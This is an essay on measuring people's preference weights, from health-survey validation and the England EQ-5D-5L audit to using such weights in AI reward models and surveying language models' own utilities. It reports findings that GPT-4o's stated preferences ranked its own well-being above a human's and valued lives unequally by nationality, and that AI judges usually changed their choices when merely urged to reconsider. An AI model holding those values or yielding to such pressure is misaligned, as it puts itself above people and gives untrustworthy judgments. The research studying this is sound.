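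A researcher can make the test harder by predicting answers to a different kind of question from the one used to estimate the weights. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, built a personal EQ-5D-5L value set for each of 874 people, using the same method of direct questions that Moolla and colleagues repeated in Germany. The value sets were then tested by predicting three forced choices by each person. Three choices per person are enough to assess the method across the whole sample, but too few to validate one person's weights, because random guesses would get all three right for one person in eight, or about 109 of the 874.

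### What people do outside the survey

A discrete choice experiment can also predict whether someone will take a treatment, but few researchers have checked such predictions against what people did. For *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018) searched more than 6,000 records and found eight studies that compared predictions with real health choices. They combined the results of six, on decisions such as vaccinating a newborn against hepatitis B or being treated for latent tuberculosis.

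The surveys correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who took the treatment (sensitivity) and 34% of those who declined it (specificity). The table applies these rates to 100 people.

| | Predicted to take it | Predicted to decline |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who take the treatment | 44 | 6 |
| 50 people who decline it | 33 | 17 |

The survey predicts correctly for 61 people, compared with 50 for a coin flip. It also predicts 77 takers when there are only 50, so a clinic that relied on it would order 27 doses too many.

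In the table, predictions that someone would decline were more reliable than predictions that someone would accept. Of the 23 predicted decliners, 74% declined the treatment, while 57% of the 77 predicted takers took it. Quaife and colleagues conclude the opposite, which holds in the combined data because about three-quarters of the people in the six studies accepted what they were offered. This high acceptance rate also made accuracy easy to achieve. Predictions from the surveys were right in 636 of 844 cases, but predicting that everyone would accept would have been right in 638.

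The surveys did contain some information. People accepted 81% of the time when a survey had predicted they would and 51% of the time when it had predicted they would decline, and the difference was in the same direction in every study. But even people predicted to decline were slightly more likely than not to accept, so the best guess for either group was that a person would accept.

The errors also went in both directions. A British survey about health checks in pharmacies predicted that 88 of 128 people would have one, and 34 did. Another, about chlamydia tests, predicted that 90 of 111 people would have one, and 107 did. Quaife and colleagues suggest that people may not want to admit interest in a chlamydia test outside a consultation. Applying the same correction for overstated intentions to both predictions would have made the second one worse.

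#### Uptake and exchange rates

Uptake is a hard test for a survey because it depends on how people value doing nothing, which the hospital doesn't need to know, as well as on the exchange rates between the treatment's attributes. Suppose a treatment scores 1.0 and doing nothing scores 1.2, so 45% of people take the treatment. A survey that gets every exchange rate right but scores doing nothing at 0.7 will predict 57%. Quaife and colleagues note that, according to other research, choice models are much more reliable on the relative importance of attributes than on absolute predictions. To check the exchange rates, a researcher would need to watch people choose between real options, such as a nearby clinic with a long wait and a distant one with a short wait.

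The six studies are also weak evidence about people in general. In two of them, the researchers knew the later choices of only about a quarter of respondents. If people who took the treatment were easier to trace, the surveys would look more accurate than they were.

Nearly all the studies concerned people's own health or their children's, whereas respondents to the kidney survey decide for strangers. The closest match in the review is Linley and Hughes's study of 41 past and present members of a Welsh committee that appraises new medicines. The study's predictions were right 64% of the time.

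#### Better models of how people differ

In *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025) extended the review to July 2024 and combined ten studies. Sensitivity was 89% and specificity 52%. At these rates, the survey would correctly identify about 45 of the takers and 26 of the decliners among the same 100 people, for a total of roughly 70 correct predictions instead of 61.

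The improvement is uncertain because the average specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 72%, and the studies differed far more than chance would explain. Surveys in clinical settings identified decliners better, as did models that allowed for differences in people's preferences, consistency and liking for doing nothing.

The most favourable results come from *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019), which surveyed 1,200 people about flu vaccination and another 1,200 about colorectal cancer screening. Researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions, which differed in how many options each question contained.

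Once the models allowed for differences in people's preferences and consistency, they predicted overall uptake correctly for both decisions. The best combination of survey and model predicted more than 93% of individual choices.

That is far above the pooled results, but the researchers singled out this combination after comparing several, which makes it look better than it is. People's general attitude to the vaccine or screening, and their experience of it, also seemed crucial. Someone who had a flu jab last winter will probably have one this winter, whatever weight an analyst gives to its side effects. The study describes the choices as "mimicking real-world decisions", and imitated decisions may be easier to predict than real ones.

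### An audit of the English values

An audit can find problems that a prediction test would miss. The fullest example concerns the first EQ-5D-5L value set for England, which Nancy Devlin and colleagues published in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018). They used interviews with 996 people, each of whom completed ten time trade-offs (TTOs) and seven forced choices between states of health. They fitted a single model to both kinds of answer, with 20 weights, one for each level of problems in each area of health.

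The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent check before NICE would use the values. Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, obtained the raw data and 82 files of model code, which academic reviewers normally don't see. They concluded that the values fell short of the standard needed for decisions. The five researchers who produced the value set disputed this conclusion point by point in a reply, van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*.

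#### Were the answers inconsistent?

Some of the ten states that each person valued were plainly worse than others. The auditors counted an answer as inconsistent if someone valued a worse state at least as highly as a better one. Of the 912 people whose answers Devlin and colleagues had kept, 47% were inconsistent on more than a fifth of the states, compared with 24% in the 1990s survey behind the old values.

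The authors objected that a tie can be sincere. A person may see that a slight problem with walking is worse than full health and still be unwilling to give up any length of life to avoid it. The interview also allowed no value below −1, so someone who gave −1 to severe problems in every area couldn't go lower for extreme problems. Among everyone interviewed, 56.7% had at least one inconsistency in the new survey, compared with 75.2% in the old one.

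Much of the disagreement is about ties. With ties included, the auditors found at least one inconsistency in 92% of people. Ties should be more common in the new questionnaire, because its five levels are closer together than the old three. But the two sides also used different samples and different thresholds. A fair comparison would leave out ties, include everyone interviewed, and count the people who were often inconsistent.

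Ties don't explain all the bad answers. About 26% of the 912 people valued some other state strictly below the worst one, which has extreme problems in all five areas.

The authors reply that such errors hardly affect the averages. They plotted the gaps between people's answers and the model's predictions and found them spread almost evenly above and below zero, even for inconsistent answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because random answers pull down the values of good states and pull up those of bad ones, so the errors can still look balanced when all the states are plotted together. Suppose one person in ten answers at random between −1 and 1, which averages zero. A state worth 0.9 will then average 0.81, and a state worth −0.3 will average −0.27. The benefit of moving a patient from the second state to the first shrinks from 1.2 to 1.08, and a model fitted to these answers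 will reproduce the smaller benefit.

#### Choices that nobody could get wrong

The auditors had fewer complaints about the forced choices, mainly because they had little to check. In every pair, each state was better than the other in some respect, so neither answer could be a mistake. If someone couldn't make consistent comparisons, the auditors wrote, "we would never be aware of it." They could test only whether one choice depended on the one before, and found no sign that it did. Forty-nine percent of respondents reported difficulty with the choices, almost as many as the 54% who had difficulty settling on an answer in the TTO.

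The auditors also pointed out that the pairs covered only 0.01% of the 4.88 million possible comparisons. The authors replied that coverage matters little if the design can estimate the weights, and cited an accepted cancer questionnaire whose values came from 0.1% of its possible states. They are right if health is a weighted sum, because estimating 20 weights doesn't require millions of comparisons. If problems interact, though, the values of most states depend on an assumption that could barely be tested with the survey.

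#### Was the model sound?

The authors have the better argument on some statistical points. The auditors criticised the model for assuming normal errors in one task and logistic errors in the other, but the authors tried both error distributions for the forced choices and got the same weights to three digits. The auditors also called a constant term in the choice model mathematically impossible, but the authors explained that it captured a habit of favouring the left or right option, like the term *b* described earlier.

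A more serious dispute concerned the model's three groups of respondents, which shared the same weights but multiplied them by different amounts. Doubling all the multipliers and halving all the weights changes no prediction, so the data can't determine either. The authors accepted this but questioned whether it mattered, since only the products enter the value set. This defends the values well, but it doesn't support any claim about the separate weights or groups.

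The auditors also found that the estimates hadn't settled. The computer had explored possible weights in a long series of random steps and averaged the results, which is reliable only once further steps stop changing the estimates. The auditors added a missing constraint and ran 60,000 steps, but the estimates still didn't settle. The authors answered that other models and methods had given very similar values. They had left many of these analyses out of the files they shared, which helps explain why the auditors reported finding no evidence of them.

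The dispute over mild states is harder to resolve. The auditors said the way the model treated the upper limit of 1 made mild problems look too harmless. The authors denied this and published the figures below.

| Slight problems in one area only | Average answer | Model's value |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Self-care | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Usual activities | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.89 | 0.94 |
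| Anxiety or depression | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Every value is 0.05 to 0.08 above the average answer, which is about the smallest difference that matters on this scale. The authors argue that the averages are too low, because errors near the upper limit can only push answers down. The model corrected a bias if the low answers were mistakes, but introduced one if they were opinions, and the answers alone can't show which they were.

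The best evidence offered for the weights is that the forced choices and the TTO, analysed separately, gave similar weights to the five areas of health. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it less likely that a flaw in one of them produced the weights. The two sets of answers are not fully independent, because the same people gave both in one interview.

#### NICE's decision

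NICE and the department also consulted four outside experts. According to NICE and DHSC's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L*, the auditors and EuroQol, the group behind the questionnaire, could suggest experts. NICE cited the audit and the experts' reports when it rejected the English values. NICE's *Position statement* required companies that had used the new questionnaire to convert their data to the old values.

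The authors pointed out that nobody had ever formally audited the old values, which therefore stayed in use without passing the test their replacement had failed. The lack of an audit doesn't make the English values sound, but a body that audits only new methods will tend to keep old ones whatever their quality.

### Why the replacement has no forced choices

NICE now uses a value set based on TTO interviews alone. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) explains that critics had objected to the design, data and modelling of the English forced choices, and particularly to the quality and interpretability of a model that combined those choices with the TTO. The study's steering group, which included NICE, therefore decided to base the values on the TTO, and the researchers saw no reason to collect forced choices they wouldn't use.

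This was a reasonable way to get a value set that people would accept, but it doesn't show that forced choices are the worse measure. The clearest failures in the audit were in the TTO answers. TTO was easier to keep because it also places states relative to being dead, which forced choices between states can't do. But dropping forced choices removed the comparison between methods that had been the English team's best defence. The researchers could have kept a few forced choices as a separate check, including some dominance tests and repeated pairs.

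They did improve the interviews. Each respondent saw how their answers ranked the states and could mark any answer they would reconsider, and the analysts excluded the marked answers. The protocol called for about 13 interviewers instead of the 48 in the English study. If an interviewer broke the rules in 40% or more of their interviews, the researchers would discard the data and retrain the interviewer. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports that independent assessors checked the data at five points. Of the 1,200 interviews, 1,102 took place by video.

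These measures address carelessness and confusion but not the starting-point effect. Someone who reviews a ranking will notice a state in the wrong place, but won't notice that all the values are too high.

### What the new values change

The estimates mentioned earlier of how the new values affect the cost per QALY come from *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026). The three researchers put the new values into the economic models behind the 39 past decisions. Two of them had also audited the English values. The table shows the median changes as NICE reports them.

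| Medicines | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| For cancer | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| For other conditions, extending life | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| For other conditions, not extending life | −37.0% | +58.8% |

Suppose a cancer medicine and a migraine medicine each cost £24,000 per QALY under the old values. With the median changes, the cancer medicine's cost per QALY falls to about £21,100 and the migraine medicine's rises to about £38,100. NICE announced in April 2026 that its threshold was now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, so the migraine medicine would go from below that range to above it.

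NICE doesn't expect many patients to lose access, because most of the medicines in the last row had very small QALY gains and a small price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY. The size of the cut depends on what the medicine replaces. To offset a 37% fall in QALYs, the medicine's extra cost over the treatment it replaces must also fall by 37%. If it costs £10,000 and replaces a treatment costing £9,000, a cut of £370 is enough. If it replaces nothing, the cut has to be £3,700.

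Lamb, writing for the British drug industry's trade association, reports that the association's analysis of 71 appraisals found a similar pattern, and warns that patients could lose some medicines. The industry has an interest in saying so, but the direction of the effect isn't in dispute. NICE made its August decision through an interim methods statement. In its April consultation, it had proposed applying the new values only to evaluations that start after the change.

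### Era, questionnaire or method?

NICE gives changes in society since the early 1990s as one reason for the update. Changing attitudes probably explain some of the difference between the two sets of values, since NICE cites research from other countries that found substantial changes over time. But several comparisons suggest that much of the difference has other causes.

Van Hout and colleagues report that British researchers repeated the old study's protocol within a few years but couldn't reproduce the distinctive features of its values, such as the large number of states rated worse than being dead. Attitudes are unlikely to have changed that quickly.

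The English and UK value sets show how much the method can matter. Both use the five-level questionnaire, but the worst state has a value of −0.285 in the English set and −0.567 in the UK set. The two studies differed in their interviews, their models and their use of forced choices, and the UK study also covered Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Some of the gap may come from changes in opinion, but the method could plausibly explain most of it. In the 1990s value set, the worst state was at −0.594, close to the UK figure, even though the era, questionnaire and method were all different. Several effects may have cancelled out, so the similar numbers don't show that nothing changed.

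The old statistical model also contained an unusual penalty, which took an extra 0.269 off the value of any state with an extreme problem in at least one area. This applied to 211 of its 243 states. A treatment that relieved a patient's only extreme problem therefore gained 0.269 on top of the value of the relief. The new survey's design assumes a plain weighted sum without this penalty. Some medicines may have become less cost-effective because they lost the extra 0.269, even if the public cares about their benefits as much as before.

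Two more surveys would help to separate the causes.

| Survey | When | Questionnaire | Interviews and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already done | Early 1990s | Three levels | Old |
| New | Now | Three levels | Old |
| New | Now | Five levels | Old |
| Already done | 2023 | Five levels | New |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between adjacent rows would show the effects of era, questionnaire and method. The estimated effects could depend on the order of the steps, for instance if the old interview confused people more when they had five levels to consider. But without a comparison like this, nobody can say how far the 59% reflects a change in what British people value.

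### When there is no behaviour to check

A researcher can check a survey about flu vaccines against records of who had one, but members of the public never allocate kidneys, so the hospital has no record of their decisions to compare with its survey. It could use transplant doctors' decisions instead, but those may be the decisions it hoped to improve. An AI will face many choices like this, including some that no person has ever had to make. Surveys are most useful where nobody can check their predictions against behaviour. Quaife and colleagues, for example, describe discrete choice experiments as particularly useful for products that don't yet exist.

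The pooled studies give little support for validating the method on choices that people do make and then trusting it on the rest, because accuracy varied so much even among health decisions. A survey that predicts vaccinations well may provide little evidence of how people would want an AI to divide a scarce drug between two hospitals.

Even where there is behaviour to compare a survey with, it isn't always the right standard. Quaife and colleagues give the example of people who commit to giving up smoking but later choose a cigarette. A survey that predicts they will quit is wrong about what they will do, so a tobacco company forecasting sales would be right to ignore it. An AI that helps people with their health might do better to follow the survey, because it may reflect what they want for themselves more accurately than their behaviour does.

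A correct prediction doesn't justify the choice it predicts, either. Suppose doctors at the hospital have passed over patients who live alone, without ever deciding that they should. Weights fitted to their past decisions could predict their future ones perfectly, but an AI that used those weights would go on passing over patients who live alone.

NICE had to consider separately whether its new values were accurate and whether using them was justified. Its equality assessment found that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis were among those who might lose out, because treatments for their conditions could look less cost-effective. NICE argued that the new values measure health benefits more accurately and that its committees can make allowances for these patients. Audits and prediction tests can help assess the claim about accuracy, but they can't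 show whether the allowances are fair to these patients.

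## Using the weights to train an AI

Even if the hospital is satisfied that its weights are accurate and fair to act on, it still has to get an AI to follow them. The most direct method skips the weights and fits a reward model to people's choices, as in chatbot training. The reward model may reflect considerations that no survey designer listed, but it has no separate weight for a year of waiting that the hospital could check or change.

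A developer can instead build a separate reward for each value and use the survey only to combine them. With two values, benefit to patients and fairness, the AI would maximise

$$R = w\,r_{\text{benefit}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{fairness}}$$

The heart-transplant policy worked this way, with six outcomes. The exchange rate is then a number that critics can dispute and the hospital can change.

The hospital could also give the weights to people who write principles for the AI. If a year of waiting is worth about two life years, they might write that a long wait can outweigh a modest difference in life expectancy but not a large one. A language model would then apply the principles to each case. Rough weights are enough for this approach, but the language model has to interpret words like "modest".

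An experiment on chatbot data shows how the direct method can go wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two replies and others had picked the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

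| Comparisons used | Scored the harmful reply higher | Picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Nobody chose the balance between helpfulness and safety in the combined model. With separate rewards, the developer could set it deliberately, but only if someone had recorded which question each rater was answering.

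### When a small error changes the AI

Even if an error in a weight hardly affects predictions of people's choices, it can change the AI that training produces, because training searches for the single best policy. Suppose the hospital can choose between two policies, each scored from 0 to 1 on benefit and fairness.

| | Benefit | Fairness | Total if benefit has weight 0.53 | Total if benefit has weight 0.58 |
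|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.618 | 0.648 |
| Policy Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.641 | 0.626 |

The totals are equal when 0.3 + 0.6*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*, or when *w* is about 0.556. Training produces Q when *w* is below that value and P when it is above, but few surveys are precise enough to distinguish a weight of 0.53 from one of 0.58.

Picking the wrong policy lowers the weighted total by only about 0.02, because the two policies are nearly tied at the switching point. But switching from Q to P lowers fairness from 0.8 to 0.3. If the weighted total leaves out something people care about, such as a minimum standard of fairness, the real loss could be much larger than 0.02.

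Optimisation also favours options whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose 100 policies all have a true score of 0.60, but their estimated scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.73. The overestimate grows as a developer searches through more options.

A sensible precaution is to train the AI several times, with weights spread across the plausible range, and compare the results. The range should cover how much the estimated weights vary with wording, starting point and method, as well as the statistical margin of error, which is often the smallest source of doubt. If the plausible weights on benefit run from 0.50 to 0.62, the hospital might train at 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62.

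Training across the range of weights may produce a policy that does well throughout. A policy that scores 0.72 on benefit and 0.58 on fairness would beat both P and Q for weights between 0.50 and about 0.61, and at 0.62 it would fall short of P by only 0.005. The hospital could adopt it without settling the exact weight. Training across the range is also enough if the resulting AIs differ only in cases that matter little.

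If the AIs would give kidneys to different patients and none of them does well across the range, the hospital has to choose between them for some other reason. Changing the weights also can't make up for a value that is missing from the list. Training on weighted sums can also miss a compromise that people would accept. A policy that scores 0.65 on benefit and 0.50 on fairness is less lopsided than P or Q, but no weight would give it the highest weighted sum of the three.

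### What pooled choices teach a reward model

A reward model trained on many people's choices combines their views, even if the developer never decides how. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model does this by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited answers, split equally among the pairs, and a model that can give each option any score. A real reward model only approximates these conditions.

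The scores rank the options by how often they won in people's choices. At the best fit, each option's predicted overall win rate equals its actual one, and options with higher scores have higher predicted win rates.

The ranking can therefore depend on which other options people saw. For example, a medical question might get three replies. Reply A is direct, B is cautious, and C is a badly written version of B. Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A.

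| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reply B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reply C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins both of its comparisons, but the reward model gives B the highest score because B always beats C. Without C, A would come first. A chatbot that produces many clumsy cautious replies during data collection could therefore lead the reward model to give cautious replies higher scores.

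The result can also be wrong if the aim is to rank replies by their average value. If the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the others value them at 0, 2 and 1, then A averages 6 and B only 1.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model can get this order wrong even when the majority in every pair favours the option with the higher average. People can also gain by lying under a Borda count. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A, their favourite, would come first.

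In another of their examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most comparisons favor answers that don't mention the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, even though the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

Averaging the strength of people's preferences would protect these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more influence to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous. The developer also can't calculate this average from choices alone, because choices don't show how much anyone cares. The two methods rank options alike if disagreement between people affects every option in the same way, but their rankings differ when some options are far more divisive than others.

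Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores. A wide range indicates that raters disagree about the reply. On the chatbot data, differences between replies accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the two kinds of comparison were combined, compared with 89% and 77% when they were kept separate. This drop could be used to detect the mixture without anyone labelling it.

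They then scored each reply at the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises replies that some raters would strongly object to. In one version, this cut the share of trick prompts on which the harmful reply won from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. In another, the share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy dropped by two points. This caution suits a chatbot that might give dangerous advice. In a hospital, it would favour the policy whose opponents objected least strongly, and the hospital should make that decision about fairness openly.

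More recent work points to a limit on what developers can correct afterwards. A 2026 paper by Luise Ge and colleagues, cited by Flanigan and Si, shows that a few comparisons per person don't contain enough information to train an AI that takes account of inequality between people. Suppose 40% of raters lose out on each of two questions. If each rater answers only one of them, developers can't tell from the data whether the same 40% lose both times.

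### Choice blindness and wrong labels

People can also fail to notice when someone changes their recorded choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, a new page showed the chosen reply alone and asked for a reason. Four of these pages showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

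Workers failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of the swaps.

The swap came after the worker had chosen, so it can't show that the recorded choice was wrong, and ordinary labelling involves no swap. The reasons people gave also suggest that many of them remembered what they had picked. The swaps therefore don't establish that the workers had no real preferences or that most labels are worthless.

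| What the explanation did | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Described the reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the reply shown in its place | 21% |
| Was too vague to tell | 35.5% |

The experiment shows that asking raters to explain their labels is a poor way to catch recording errors. Wu cites one such error in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. The scoring bug went unnoticed for months, and correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of the examples. A fifth of the explanations in the experiment justified a choice the person hadn't made, which is also a reason to be cautious about explanations in general.

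#### How much do wrong labels matter?

Wu measured the damage by training reward models on 160,800 comparisons with some of the labels reversed at random. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap in score between the preferred and rejected replies halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, compared with 32.6% for a model with two billion. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model scores the preferred reply higher, barely changed. The table shows results for the smaller model.

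| Labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the model with no reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Reversed labels can nearly halve the gap between two replies' scores, but the better reply still scores higher. If 80% of people prefer one reply and a fifth of the labels are reversed, the share who prefer it in the data falls to 68% and the gap in scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A developer could rescale the scores and lose little, as with weights that shrink because respondents are tired.

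The last column is more worrying, because a reward model's individual rankings shape the AI trained on it, and its average accuracy does not. A tenth of the labels changed how the model ranked about a tenth of the pairs, but accuracy hardly fell, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the change. But some of these differences might have appeared between two models trained on identical labels.

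Wu then tested the effect on the replies an AI would give. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, and Wu selected the reply that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels then scored the selected replies. Picking the best of 64 gained 0.335 points with the original labels and almost nothing when half were reversed. The second result was inevitable, because reversing half the labels at random leaves no information in them. But the scores from the model trained on the half-reversed labels kept rising as the number of replies to choose from increased, so a developer watching those scores would have thought that the AI was improving. That model's scores also depended more on the length of replies.

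The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps nearly ruined the reward model, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did it little harm. Reversing every label in the small-gap group is a harsher test than real raters would provide, since someone who can't decide between two similar replies should pick each about half the time.

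Real datasets probably contain enough inconsistent labels for this to matter. Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels in the original data were already wrong, and the workers in the first experiment agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Some of these mismatches are honest disagreement, which filtering out inconsistent raters would also remove. The larger model's tolerance of errors may reassure developers somewhat, because commercial reward models are usually even larger, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

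Replacing the raters with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu politely told 15 models that they had preferred the reply they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some apparently relied on their own written reasons to spot the error. One model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given only a label, without reasons. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but urged the models to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. A developer should therefore keep other people's opinions out of what an AI judge reads.

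### Giving the AI a survey of its own

After training, a developer can check what the AI has learned by giving it forced choices too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 language models and 500 imaginary outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Each model had to pick which of two outcomes it preferred and answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a random utility model to the answers.

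The larger models' answers were consistent, with fewer than 1% of the triples forming cycles, compared with 25% for random answers. But some of the exchange rates were disturbing. The answers of GPT-4o, then a leading model, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

Nobody asked GPT-4o how many Americans were worth one Japanese person. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives in each country,

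$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

and looked for the numbers at which two curves reached the same height. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in *b* produces an exchange rate of ten to one. If *a* is 2, the same difference gives only about three to one. The direction of the bias is therefore easier to establish than its size.

They also tried to change a model's preferences. They had a language model play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data, recorded its choices, and trained a smaller model to match them. The smaller model's agreement with the majority of simulated citizens rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. This is good evidence that a developer can train a model to reproduce a set of choices, but weak evidence of real citizens' values, because no citizens took part.

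#### Indifference and wording

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference, since the two orders average out to an even split. Treating such answers as even splits also improved the fit of their models.

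The car example supports this interpretation, because the answers changed sensibly with the amount. But an even split could also come from a model that finds both options compelling, or one that hasn't processed the question. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that an indifferent model with no bias towards the first option should give each label a probability of one half. Researchers can often read these probabilities directly from the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) instead adds "Equal" and "Depends" as possible answers and reports how often models use them. Either method is better than inferring indifference from a habit of choosing "A".

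Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed when they rephrased the question, relabelled the options or inserted long programming logs before it. But all these versions asked the model directly about its preferences. In practice, a model usually makes such choices while doing a task.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same kind of choice while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate of ten lives to one could become four to one, or 25 to one. More capable models weren't more consistent. In a related test on countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices between tasks more often than a much smaller model did.

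The number of options matters too. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o rarely chose actions based on sanctity when it had several options, but agreed with them fairly often when each was presented alone.

#### Does a better option win more often?

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a test resembling the dominance tests in human surveys. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

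| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, these models are less coherent than their low rate of cycles suggests. Letting a model reason first helped more than using a larger model, so a hospital whose AI will reason before allocating a kidney should also let it reason during testing.

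A survey can also show whether training changed the weights. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake. They used the multiple-choice answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of training on preferences. The starting model appeared to affect the final weights more than the preference data did, although they compared only two of each. A developer should therefore survey the AI both before and after training.

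Finally, an AI may not act on the preferences it states. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, free-form answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also describes a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. The hospital should therefore have its AI make allocation decisions from realistic patient files, work out the exchange rates those decisions imply, and compare them with the rates it meant to teach.

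### Asking for reasons, values or rules

Some researchers think developers should ask people for something other than choices. A choice between two replies doesn't show why someone made it, and developers often need the reason to handle a new case.

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), a chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. The chatbot tried to move each person from slogans like "pro-choice" to what they would pay attention to when giving advice. One person might want to help the girl make her own decision, and another might want to help her find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two such values was wiser for that situation.

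Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the outcome was fair even if their own value hadn't come out on top. Values held by women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest even though nobody had designated these women as experts, whereas a reward model would have counted their choices the same as anyone else's.

This is the best evidence for any of the alternatives, but it shows only how people felt about the process. Klingefjord and colleagues left training an AI for later work. Judging which of two values is wiser is also a pairwise comparison, so wording and order could still affect the answers, and the answers could still form cycles. The chatbot that interviews people may also supply some of their reasons. People who can justify a reply they rejected might also endorse a well-written value that the chatbot attributes to them.

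Flanigan and Si propose an untested method called priority-aware learning, in which people still compare pairs of options but also state their priorities in words, and the developer uses those priorities to interpret their choices. After each comparison, the program asks the person why they chose as they did, adds any new priority to their list, and reinterprets their earlier answers in light of it. If someone first mentions equal treatment after the tenth pair, for example, the program revises what it inferred from the first nine. The person can read the final list and correct it.

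The strongest argument for this method is that people choose the attributes themselves. An ordinary survey can leave out attributes they care about, and no amount of data can fix that. Flanigan and Si argue that even a rough version of someone's real priorities is better than a precise model that leaves them out. But the method would still use comparisons to set the weights, so the weights could change with the wording, the range of levels and the day of the survey. Comparisons of single cases also couldn't measure the concerns about overall patterns that cancel out of people's answers.

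Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* against using preferences as the target, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values, some values can't be reduced to a common scale, and preferences change with context. They propose that an AI instead follow standards appropriate to its role and agreed by the people it affects. For example, we expect a transplant doctor to treat similar patients alike, not to act on the public's average preference. People who would never agree on the value of a life year might still agree on that standard for the doctor.

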